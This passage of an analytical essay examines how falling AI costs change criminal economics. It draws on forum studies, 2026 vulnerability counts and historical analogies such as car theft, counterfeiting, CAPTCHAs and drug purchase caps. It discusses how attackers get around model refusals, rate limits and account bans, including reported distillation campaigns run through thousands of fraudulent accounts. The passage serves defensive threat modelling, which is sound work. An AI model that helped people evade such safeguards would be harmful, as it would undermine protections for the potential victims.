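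Most of the benefit went to people who could already program and used AI to save time on ordinary coding. Beginners found it less useful than the ready-made scripts on the forums, many of which are free. Because those scripts already existed, the effort of writing code had not been holding back most of this crime. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of forum members using language models to discover new vulnerabilities.

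AI made more difference in bulk schemes with tiny margins, such as websites filled with generated text to earn advertising money, networks of fake social media accounts and some romance scams. The profit formula predicts gains in such schemes, because saving a few cents per attempt matters when each attempt earns only a few cents. But a typical scheme, which repeated a low-return activity many times, brought in perhaps a few hundred dollars a week and still took a good deal of manual work.

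The forums also show the reward shrinking as costs fall. Operators of advertising websites complained that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were reducing their income, and they responded by producing even more pages. Some romance scammers believed they were losing victims to chatbots. In 2026, members often announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. A threat model that lowers the attacker's costs but leaves the reward unchanged will overestimate profits wherever attackers compete for the same victims or buyers.

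Refusals by commercial models appear to have held back some misuse. After late 2024, forum members reported that ways around them were harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such safeguards add enough friction to limit large-scale use by beginners but don't stop determined attackers.

The smaller study, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, covers 163 conversations on 21 forums between January and July 2025. It found growing curiosity about AI, along with doubts about whether it worked and worries about its effects on criminals' business models and security. The worry about security belongs under expected penalty, because an offender who thinks that using an AI service could expose them will count that risk against using it, even if the service is nearly free.

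These findings seem to conflict with RAND's evidence that novices with an AI agent can now solve hacking exercises, but a criminal also has to choose a victim and get paid. The forum studies may miss some successful methods, because people who find a profitable one have reason to keep it quiet, and Hughes and colleagues did not cover closed groups or states. They argue that a successful method would normally have led others to sell tools and guides for it, and they found little sign of such a market. Both forum studies also end before September 2026, when Britain's cybersecurity agency began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

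### The 2026 vulnerability counts

Counts of software vulnerabilities are another test, since AI has made these flaws much cheaper to find. The 2026 count had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the total for 2025.

Exploitation has grown more slowly. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identifies 495 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4 percent of the number published in the period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 found with AI, or 1.3 percent.

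If the percentage of published flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number exploited rises as more flaws are published. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 published flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports for all of 2025. The increase in the first half of 2026 was modest, with 495 exploited flaws, about 12 percent more than half the 2025 figure.

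Other organisations count differently and disagree about the trend:

| Source | Newly published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than 35,000 in the first half of 2026 (implied by the 1.4 percent) | 495, against 884 in all of 2025 |
| Google | 5,045 in January 2026, 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| Rapid7, a security company | 8,539 serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026, double the year before | About 40 newly exploited, roughly unchanged |

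Google's figures put exploitation about two-thirds above the 2025 monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google*). *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the growth in Google's data as almost 100 percent. Rapid7 (2026) found almost no growth. VulnCheck's and Google's counts suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the source.

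Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, with no flood of attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. They think AI may be making it easier to work out an attack from a published fix. VulnCheck's data on the speed of exploitation are mixed. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200.

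A lot of low-cost AI output doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, and VulnCheck rejected entries most often because they contained no exploit code.

These counts record each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, so they can't show whether attacks have increased. If attackers already had more usable flaws than they had time to exploit, as Murphy and Stone argue, finding more would change little, while cheaper labour could multiply attacks that use flaws already on the list. Counts of attempts and victims, broken down by organisation size, would be a better test of whether small companies are losing their protection.

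### Where cheap AI changes little

A lower model fee matters most when the fee is what makes an attack unprofitable. The table applies the profit formula to four hypothetical attacks, before and after a tenfold fall in the fee. "Other costs" include human time and the expected penalty.

| Attack | Expected reward | Model fee | Other costs | Profit now | Profit after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
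| Fraud that already pays | $10 | $1 | $2 | $7 | $7.90 |
| Automated break-in at a small company | $20 | $30 | $5 | −$15 | $12 |
| Fraud that needs a courier | $200 | $30 | $250 | −$80 | −$53 |
| Attack beyond the model's ability | $0 | $30 | $5 | −$35 | −$8 |

Only the break-in becomes worth making, so it needs a new entry in the threat model. The existing fraud may grow, but the threat model should already include it.

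The courier fraud stays unprofitable because most of its cost is physical work. Weapons are a more serious case. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and making a radiological one requires radioactive material, whereas a cyberattack can be launched from a laptop. A cheaper model doesn't lower the price of the laboratory, but it could still increase the danger by supplying knowledge the attacker lacked, which would raise the success rate.

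Cashing out can be a bottleneck in the same way. Hughes and colleagues describe it, along with administration and dealing with customers, as a major barrier to expanding many criminal businesses. Up to the end of 2025, they found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this work. In 2026 they found some, mostly about routine administration and running fake accounts, so part of the barrier may be starting to weaken.

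Skill is the least dependable of these limits. An attack that never succeeds has an expected reward of zero, so no fall in price can make it profitable. But if a new model could complete the last attack in the table even once in a hundred attempts, for a reward of $1,000, the expected reward would rise to $10 per attempt, and the attacker would make a profit of $2 per attempt at the lower fee.

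## What happened when other crimes became cheap

Car theft and counterfeiting both became much easier in the United States in recent decades. The records of what followed help test the expectations that crime rises when attempts become easier and that casual offenders are the first to take advantage.

### Hyundai and Kia thefts

An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without the right key. In 2015, it was standard on only 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia models, against 96 percent of other manufacturers' models, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American nonprofit that analyses insurance claims. After 2020, online videos spread a quick way to start the unprotected cars. The videos removed most of the one-time effort of learning the method, which needed no expensive equipment. The expected penalty was already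 low, since police cleared only 9 percent of American vehicle thefts in 2022, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Trends in Motor Vehicle Theft* (2024).

The institute measures theft in claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one car insured for one year. Claims include stolen parts and belongings as well as whole cars. Before 2020, the rate for Hyundais and Kias was close to the national average of under three. The rate rose above 37 among the cars that the manufacturers later identified as needing a fix.

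The combined rate for all manufacturers stayed under three from 2019 to 2024, so anyone watching only the national average would have missed the surge. A threat model based only on the total number of attacks could similarly miss a surge against one vulnerable product.

The thefts also rose in some places well before others. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that Hyundai and Kia theft claims were over 30 times their 2019 level in Wisconsin and over 10 times in Colorado. In Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago and several other cities, police data collected by USAFacts show a clear jump only in June 2022, when the videos went viral. The rest of the country therefore had about a year's warning from the early states.

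Teenagers joined in, but the evidence that they came first is weak. *‘Performance crime’ on TikTok and YouTube is driving up car thefts* (Lauer and Hadero, 2023) reports that police in a dozen cities linked the videos to a rise in juvenile arrests. Criminologists cautioned that inexperienced thieves are easier to catch, so arrests would overstate their share of thefts. The FBI's *Motor Vehicle Theft, 2019 to 2023* (2024) reports that the rate of juvenile offenders fell from 2019 to 2021 and then rose until 2023, while the adult rate rose and then fell. That timing fits the viral videos, but the figures cover every kind of vehicle theft, and adults made up 85.6 percent of known offenders over the five years.

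### What the software fix achieved

Hyundai first responded by working with TikTok and other platforms to remove the videos, but new ones kept appearing, and fresh waves of thefts followed. Michael Scott, a former St. Louis police officer who directs the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, told Lauer and Hadero that a similar technique for stealing General Motors cars had spread around the country in the 1990s without social media, though more slowly. Removing videos might therefore have slowed the method's spread, but it was unlikely to stop it for good.

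In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering free software that stops their cars from starting without a key in the ignition. About 8.3 million cars were involved, according to *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, an announcement from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The software worked only if the driver locked the doors with the key fob, and it came with a window sticker to warn off thieves.

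The Highway Loss Data Institute compared upgraded cars with eligible cars that had not received the software, adjusting for differences such as model, state, registered vehicles per square mile and the driver's age. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reports the institute's first estimates, which were 53 and 64 percent. The gap narrowed partly because thefts of cars without the upgrade were falling too.

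The comparison was not randomised. Owners who got the upgrade may also have parked more carefully, in which case the software accounts for less of the difference in thefts. Upgraded cars also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged them in failed attempts. If so, the software often stopped the theft but not the attempt, and owners still had to pay for repairs.

By December 2024, 22 months after the launch, about 40 percent of eligible cars had the software. The manufacturers put the figure at about 60 percent by July 2024, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. The institute's count may include scrapped cars, which would explain part of the difference.

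Theft claims for the eligible cars fell by about 70 percent between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, far more than the software could have achieved by protecting only the cars that had it. If 40 percent of the cars had the software and it cut thefts of those cars by 46 percent, total thefts would fall by about 18 percent. With 60 percent coverage, they would fall by only about 28 percent.

The institute suggests that the upgrade and greater public awareness may have deterred thieves from trying even unprotected cars, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The craze may also have passed, and Connecticut's state police credit their own targeted enforcement. A general decline in car theft cannot be the whole explanation, because the two brands' share of American vehicle thefts fell from 21 percent in 2023 to 14 percent in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But the Hyundai Elantra was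 still the country's most stolen car in 2025.

Hyundai and Kia did not agree to a stronger fix until December 2025, about four years after the first large rises in thefts in Wisconsin and Colorado. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) records the states' allegation that thieves could easily bypass the software, and did. Under the settlement, the companies agreed to offer owners of all eligible cars a free metal guard for the ignition, which they had previously offered only for the roughly 20 percent of affected cars that could not take the software. They also agreed to fit immobilisers to every future car they sell in the United States.

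### Counterfeiting with home printers

For centuries, making a convincing counterfeit banknote took an engraver's skill and a printing press. Digital equipment made both unnecessary for a passable copy. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), written for the agency that prints U.S. money, describes a professional image-processing system that cost about $1 million in 1981. By the time of the study, a home computer and software costing less than $2,000 could do far more. Good scanners cost a few hundred dollars or less, and inkjet printers were common in homes.

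The study sorts counterfeiters into five classes:

- **Primitive:** an individual who alters notes by hand, with very little effect on the total.
- **Opportunist:** typically a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who prints a few notes on home or office equipment and spends them in shops.
- **Petty criminal:** someone who uses the same equipment with better paper and inks, and intends to keep doing it.
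- **Professional criminal:** a trained printer, often in a criminal group, who produces large stocks of notes and distributes them through criminal networks.
- **State-sponsored:** an organisation that reproduces the government's own printing processes, sometimes with a political aim.

Casual counterfeiters arrived in large numbers. The National Research Council reports that digital methods accounted for less than 20 percent of the counterfeiting operations that American authorities shut down in 1995 and 93 percent in 2001. Their share of the counterfeit money detected in the United States rose more slowly, from under 1 percent in 1995 to 54 percent in 2005, because most of the new operations were small.

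Professional counterfeiters kept working. The table below groups the Secret Service's 2005 figures by the class of counterfeiter that mainly used each printing method. The last column shows seizures as a share of all counterfeits detected.

| Class | Passed in the US | Passed abroad | Seized before use | Share seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist and petty criminal | $31.3 million | Under $0.1 million | $7.4 million | 19% |
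| Professional criminal | $23.5 million | $0.8 million | $22.1 million | 48% |
| State-sponsored | $1.4 million | $3.9 million | $5.6 million | 51% |

The authorities seized about half of the detected counterfeit notes from professional and state-sponsored producers before anyone could spend them, but only a fifth of those from casual counterfeiters. Large producers keep stocks and need distributors, which investigators can find. A teenager who prints three $20 notes and spends them the same evening leaves much less to seize.

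### Why counterfeiting did not get out of control

Counterfeiting turned out to be less serious than the National Research Council had expected in earlier reports. In 1985 the council warned that colour copiers could create an "intractable enforcement problem" and seriously erode confidence in the currency, and in 1993 it named systems combining a scanner, computer and printer as the most important threat ahead. It correctly predicted the technology and the new kind of offender, but the value of counterfeits passed in the United States stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year while the amount of genuine currency in circulation grew by about 6.5 percent a year.

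The forecasts may have been wrong about the total, or they may have prompted the measures that kept it down. The government redesigned its notes from 1990 onwards to make them harder to copy. It also helped close large foreign counterfeiting operations, especially in Colombia, and seizures of counterfeit notes abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005.

Comparisons with other currencies suggest that such measures matter. The study gives about 5 counterfeits per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The many $1 notes, which few people copy, pull the American average down, but even the $100 note had only about 30 per million. Counterfeiters in all these places could buy much the same printers, so equipment prices cannot explain a difference this large.

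Under an international agreement, commercial colour printers have built-in controls that detect certain features of major currencies and block printing. Some scanners and image software have similar controls. The National Research Council says these controls "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but would not stop a determined hacker. It doesn't estimate how many counterfeits they prevented. Even with these controls, more than half of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 2005 were digital.

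The council judged that the security features on American notes did not significantly deter professional counterfeiters or states either. It relied on law enforcement to deal with those two groups, and on shopkeepers, bank staff and machines to catch casual counterfeiters' notes.

A counterfeiter earns nothing until somebody accepts the note. The council used a mathematical model to compare two imaginary security features. One prevents 10 percent of attempts to make a fake and 90 percent of attempts to spend one, while the other does the reverse. The first leaves a third as much fake money in circulation, because fakes that are easier to spot pass through fewer hands. The council invented these percentages to illustrate the method and warned against basing policy on such a simple model. Still, the example shows why a defender should compare a control on the tool with a check at the point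 where the offender tries to profit.

### Casual offenders and built-in controls

In both cases, an easy method attracted casual offenders who could complete the crime themselves. A teenager could start a car and drive it away, or print a $20 note and buy lunch with it, without needing a buyer, a money launderer or a customer list. An AI-assisted crime that ends with a direct payment to the offender could attract the same kind of offender, but one that requires selling data or negotiating a ransom is less likely to.

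The forum study by Hughes and colleagues is consistent with this distinction, since it found that cashing out was a major barrier. It also found that refusals by commercial models limit beginners more than determined offenders, which is similar to the council's view of printer controls. Neither source measures how many crimes these safeguards prevented.

A threat model therefore should not assume that casual offenders always come first, or that professionals leave when amateurs arrive. In counterfeiting, opportunists and petty criminals came to dominate fakes of $50 and below, while professionals remained the main source of fake $100 notes. Controls aimed at one group would probably have had little effect on the other.

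Protection spread slowly in both cases because unprotected cars and banknotes stayed in use. Car owners had to visit a dealer to get the protection, and many had not done so after nearly two years. The problem is harder to solve for banknotes because the United States has never recalled its currency or declared old notes worthless. Cashiers therefore have to recognise several designs, including some without the newer security features.

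### Where AI differs

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once, whereas Hyundai had to wait for owners to visit a dealer. Open-weight models are harder to fix than cars or banknotes, because anyone can copy them without limit and the developer cannot alter or recall the copies. Releasing a safer version gives no protection from people who keep using the old one. A downloaded model also doesn't wear out as a car does, although newer software may make it less useful to an attacker.

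The cost of AI is also falling much faster. The price of image processing fell from $1 million to $2,000, a factor of 500, over about 25 years, an average decline of roughly 22 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues measured a five- to tenfold yearly decline for AI, and at that rate a 500-fold drop would take about 2.7 to 3.9 years. The price of a fixed AI capability would fall roughly 20- to 70-fold in the 22 months it took to get new software into 40 percent of the eligible cars.

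A car thief or counterfeiter also has to be present for nearly every offence, so a surge in crime needs either more offenders or busier ones. AI agents let one person commit many offences without being present for most of them, as did the hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026. The number of offenders, which clearly showed the change in counterfeiting, could therefore stay flat while attacks multiplied.

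Spam email and robocalls (automated phone calls) resemble AI misuse more closely than car theft does, in that one sender can make millions of attempts from a distance and nearly all of them fail. If one spam message in ten million earns $100, a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message is more than enough to remove the profit, though the same charge per attempt would not deter a car thief.

Unlike the defences for cars and banknotes, those against spam and phone fraud mostly work on the network that carries the attempt, not the equipment that produces it. Spam filters block messages before anyone reads them. Caller authentication lets phone companies check whether a caller is entitled to use the number on display, which makes false numbers easier to detect and calls easier to trace. It does not show that the caller is honest, since a fraudster can call from a number they are entitled to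 use. An AI-written message sent by phone or email has to get past the same defences, even if the model that wrote it has no safeguards.

Finally, the flaw in the Hyundais and Kias stayed the same while the manufacturers worked on a fix, whereas an AI system's abilities may change before a defence is ready. The National Research Council faced a slower version of this problem with counterfeiting. It expected software to give casual counterfeiters the skill of a graphics specialist within 5 to 10 years, and concluded that the printed image would eventually stop being a useful defence. It therefore recommended moving to special materials and manufacturing processes far beyond what an opportunist could imitate. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalents are obstacles that a better model does not remove, such as the need for a laboratory or a bank account.

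## Making attempts harder and limiting their number

Friction protects a service only while it burdens attackers. A puzzle that takes computing time gets easier to solve as computers improve, and a long sign-up form takes an attacker almost no effort once an AI agent can fill it in. Other friction requires something that software can't produce, such as money, a legal identity or the attention of one particular person. Efforts to stop junk email and automated sign-ups show how easily a defender can choose friction that barely hinders attackers.

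### Charging for email in computing time

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before each email. Someone who sends a few messages a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer who sends millions would run out of computing time. In hashcash, the best-known version of this "proof-of-work", the computer searches by trial and error for a string of characters that gives a particular kind of result when put through a standard formula. The search is slow, but the recipient's computer can check the answer quickly. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse it.

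Whether this works depends on how long the puzzle takes. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, first calculated the necessary time from what spammers earned. A computer cost about $1 a day to buy and run, so a spammer who wanted a profit of $100 a day from 100 computers needed each one to bring in $2. Spammers charged advertisers roughly 0.005 cents per message, so each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took about 2.2 seconds per message would limit each computer to that number.

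But puzzles could raise the price of spam by making it scarce, and spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message. Advertisers could afford that. About three messages in 100,000 led to a sale, so each sale would cost them $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At 0.1 cents a message, a computer could earn $2 by sending only 2,000 messages, so each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to solve.

The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, well below 2,000, but an honest sender's machine might take four times as long as a spammer's to solve each puzzle, which would leave only about an eightfold margin.

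Laurie and Clayton considered a second calculation more realistic because spammers sent much of their mail through other people's insecure computers and paid for neither the machines nor the electricity. If spammers controlled a million such computers, each would have to be limited to 250 messages a day to cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate email. Each message would then need a puzzle that took nearly six minutes to solve, and honest senders could send about four times their typical daily volume.

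Averages also obscure the effect on the people who would be hit hardest. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 messages, but a few sent hundreds. Depending on the margin, the puzzles would have prevented 0.6 to 1.6 percent of customers, or roughly 300 to 800 people, from sending all their usual mail. Measured by the hour, the share rose to between 5 and 13 percent, because many people switch on a computer, send everything at once and switch it off again.

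According to an article on CircleID, a website about the internet industry, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made the idea unusable. The article also describes a fix proposed by Camp and Liu, who combined the puzzle with a record of each sender's reputation. A computer that suddenly starts sending mail for the first time is at least 95 percent likely to be sending spam, so a system could give new senders harder puzzles than established ones.

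A computing puzzle would do even less against a more expensive attack. In 2004, at $1 a day for a computer, 43 seconds of computing cost about 0.05 cents. The hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 was already paying $4.17 per target. AI companies' per-token fees add much more to the cost of each use, but they have the same weakness as the puzzles, because an attacker who has stolen a customer's credentials leaves the customer to pay.

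### The price of solving a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA asks a website's visitor to do something easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Attackers can avoid spending their own time on CAPTCHAs by paying other people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight services that paid workers to solve customers' CAPTCHAs. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand, commonly $2. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one service got about 86 to 89 percent right.

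Competition for unskilled work pushed prices down even without AI. Workers could earn $10 per thousand tasks in 2007, but by 2010 the usual rate was 75 cents and some earned 50 cents. Over that period, employers shifted their hiring from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Requiring human time makes attempts expensive only when the task needs a particular person or a rare skill.

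In 2010, hiring workers to solve CAPTCHAs was usually a better option than using software. The operator of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time". One program solved reCAPTCHA, a widely used CAPTCHA, with 18 to 30 percent accuracy, but reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles within about six weeks of the program's publication. The researchers calculated that a program with 30 percent accuracy that cost $10,000 to develop would need more than 65 million uses before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved.

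AI has since made it possible to solve some CAPTCHAs with high accuracy, and a general model that reads images doesn't need a new program for each puzzle. Suppose adapting a model to a new CAPTCHA costs $100 and the model gets 90 percent right. Leaving aside the fee for running the model, the attacker would recover that cost after about 220,000 uses instead of 65 million. Changing the puzzle would then be nearly as much trouble for the website as for the attacker.

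The saving per attempt is still tiny because workers charged so little. Websites also tend to ask for a CAPTCHA when someone opens an account, which spreads the cost over everything the account does. If an attacker pays 0.2 cents to open an account and sends 100 messages from it, the CAPTCHA adds 0.002 cents to each message, less than half of what spammers charged per message in 2004.

An honest user who also takes 14 seconds to solve a CAPTCHA, and values their time at $10 an hour, loses almost 4 cents' worth of time, or 20 to 40 times what an attacker would have paid in 2010. Some potential customers leave instead. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog page about the research, nevertheless presents CAPTCHAs as a useful first filter, because they remove some attackers before a website needs more expensive and intrusive defences.

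### Refusals as friction

When a commercial AI model refuses a request, the attacker has to do the work another way, get around the refusal or switch models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how much help attackers could get without serious effort in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). It ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to expansion.

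An AI grader, which the researchers had checked against human experts, scored each response from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use it. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and material ready for immediate use 4. Across all models, 88.5 percent of responses scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 percent scored 4 or more.

Two of the models were open-weight versions retrained to remove their refusals. They scored 4 or more in 22.5 percent of responses, about four times the rate for all models, including these two. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, had the highest predicted score, 3.26, on the more favourable of two sets of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher, which suggests that safeguards made more difference than ability.

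One low-effort attempt to get around refusals raised the average score by 0.86 points, though most responses still offered little that a criminal could use directly. Another made no detectable difference.

The study measures the friction a casual user meets. Mai and colleagues expect that experts would be better at defeating safeguards, but they did not test this. They fixed every request in advance, so the "criminal" could not respond to the model's replies. The scores reflect how usable the material looked to a grader, not whether it would have deceived a victim. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

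Finding a way around a refusal is a fixed cost, because the attacker can reuse the workaround until the developer closes it. Workarounds on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied usually lasted less than a week. Suppose one takes $500 worth of time to find and lasts a week. An attacker who uses it ten times pays $50 per use, while one who uses it 100,000 times pays half a cent. Refusals therefore cost the most per use for people who want to misuse a model only occasionally. A developer can raise the cost for bulk users by closing workarounds faster. If the workaround in this example lasted a day, an attacker working at the same pace would pay seven times as much per use.

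### Rate limits and the price of an account

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that one try fails is (1 − p), and the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N. The table shows how much a cap on N achieves at different success rates.

| Success rate per try | 5 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
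|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A cap on attempts works best against attacks that rarely succeed. If each try has a 0.01 percent chance of success, cutting 1,000 tries to 100 reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once by almost nine-tenths. At 10 percent per try, the same cut makes no practical difference. If a better model raises the chance per try from 0.1 to 1 percent, the provider has to lower the cap from 100 tries to 10 to keep the attacker's overall chance below 10 percent.

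The calculation assumes that the attacker has one account. With more accounts, the cap becomes a price:

added cost per use = price of an account ÷ uses before the cap or ban

An account that costs 50 cents and lasts for 500 attempts adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each attempt. If the provider bans the account after five attempts, the added cost rises to 10 cents. That is enough to remove the profit from an attack that earns $1,000 once in 10,000 attempts, an average of 10 cents per attempt, but it hardly matters to one that succeeds once in ten. Accounts that have passed an identity check can cost more, which raises the cost per attempt proportionally.

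A cap that resets adds less to the cost of each use than a ban does. If the 50-cent account allows 500 uses a month and stays open for a year, it provides 6,000 uses at less than a hundredth of a cent each. The cap slows the attacker down, but an attacker in a hurry can buy more accounts.

The 2025 scan of 2,849 smart contracts shows how quickly a ban can become inadequate. The scan made a profit of about 8 cents per contract, so if accounts cost 50 cents each, a provider could have removed the profit by banning each account after six contracts. If scanning became 70 percent cheaper, the profit would rise to 93 cents per contract. Even banning each account after one contract would then add only 50 cents to the cost, leaving a profit of 43 cents.

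### Purchase limits on a cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient of illicit methamphetamine made in the United States. American controls on it show how buyers respond when a cap applies to each person. States began restricting sales in 2004, and a 2006 federal law limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month and required sellers to check identification and keep a log. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares these caps with electronic tracking and prescription-only sale.

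The caps seemed to work at first. The number of methamphetamine labs, dumpsites and related equipment that police reported fell from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 it had risen back above 15,000. Officials blamed a simpler production method that needed less of the capped drug, and "smurfing", in which many people each buy the legal amount for the same producer. These buyers could resell a box that cost $7 or less in a shop for $30 to $100. The caps had therefore raised the price at least fourfold for producers who bought from them, and many still paid it.

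Electronic tracking connected pharmacies' logs so that a customer could not exceed the limit by visiting several of them. In 2011, the system blocked the sale of more than 480,000 boxes in 11 states, about 3 percent of the boxes that customers tried to buy. But it applied the limit to each buyer separately, and smurfing splits purchases among many buyers. In Kentucky, which began tracking in mid-2008, lab incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy 664 grams over nine months, with only one purchase blocked. They bought about 9.5 grams per ID, which is roughly one month's allowance.

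Blocking sales also deprived the police of some evidence. Under earlier systems in Indiana and Tennessee, investigators could identify suspects by looking for buyers who exceeded the limit. Once the system stopped buyers at the limit, investigators found suspects harder to pick out. An AI company that imposes a hard cap could lose the same kind of evidence.

Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in 2006, and Mississippi followed in 2010. In GAO's statistical analysis, Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of over 90 percent in the rate of methamphetamine lab incidents, after adjusting for other factors. Other evidence makes the rule's effect less clear. Two other studies had reached a different conclusion, Oregon's incidents had already fallen by nearly 63 percent before the rule, and neighbouring states without it saw declines of 76 to 94 percent between 2005 and 2011. Missouri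 offers a closer comparison, because incidents rose by almost 7 percent statewide from 2010 to 2011 but fell by nearly half in the south-eastern area, where most communities had introduced the requirement.

Getting repeated prescriptions is harder than making repeated purchases, because a health professional has to approve each prescription. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no lab whose supplies had come from a fraudulent or improper prescription. Some buyers went to other states instead. Stores in neighbouring states recorded over 172,000 purchases with Mississippi IDs, though some of these were for colds. Methamphetamine also remained widely available in Oregon, because traffickers brought it in from Mexico and elsewhere.

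The rule placed a heavy burden on people with colds. Recorded sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi fell 74 percent, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the missing units would have gone to labs, and some patients presumably used other remedies, so GAO could not quantify the harm to consumers. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) cites an estimate that a national rule would cut use by 83 percent and leave roughly 60 million people without treatment for colds or allergies. The trade association for makers of nonprescription medicines backed the study behind this estimate and had an interest in a high figure, but the predicted fall in use is close to the drop in Mississippi.

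### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

AI companies have encountered a version of smurfing in distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors from using its Claude models for it and does not sell access to Claude in China. A distiller needs a huge number of ordinary-looking answers, so a cap on each account should be a serious obstacle.

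Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They gained access through illicit resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes a further 29 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's later figures for Alibaba's busiest day.

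| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |

On that busiest day, the average account made more exchanges than the average account in the three companies' campaigns made over the whole campaign. Bans were evidently not stopping accounts after a handful of uses. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). All these figures come from Anthropic, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Because the per-account figures are averages, some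 accounts may have made many more exchanges than others.

Over 670 exchanges, a $20 account adds 3 cents to the cost of each exchange, and a 50-cent account adds less than a tenth of a cent. If Anthropic had banned every account after five exchanges, the three companies would have needed 3.2 million accounts for the same 16 million exchanges. At 50 cents each, those accounts would have cost $1.6 million, which a large company might still pay for a better model. Finding that many accounts could have been harder than paying for them.

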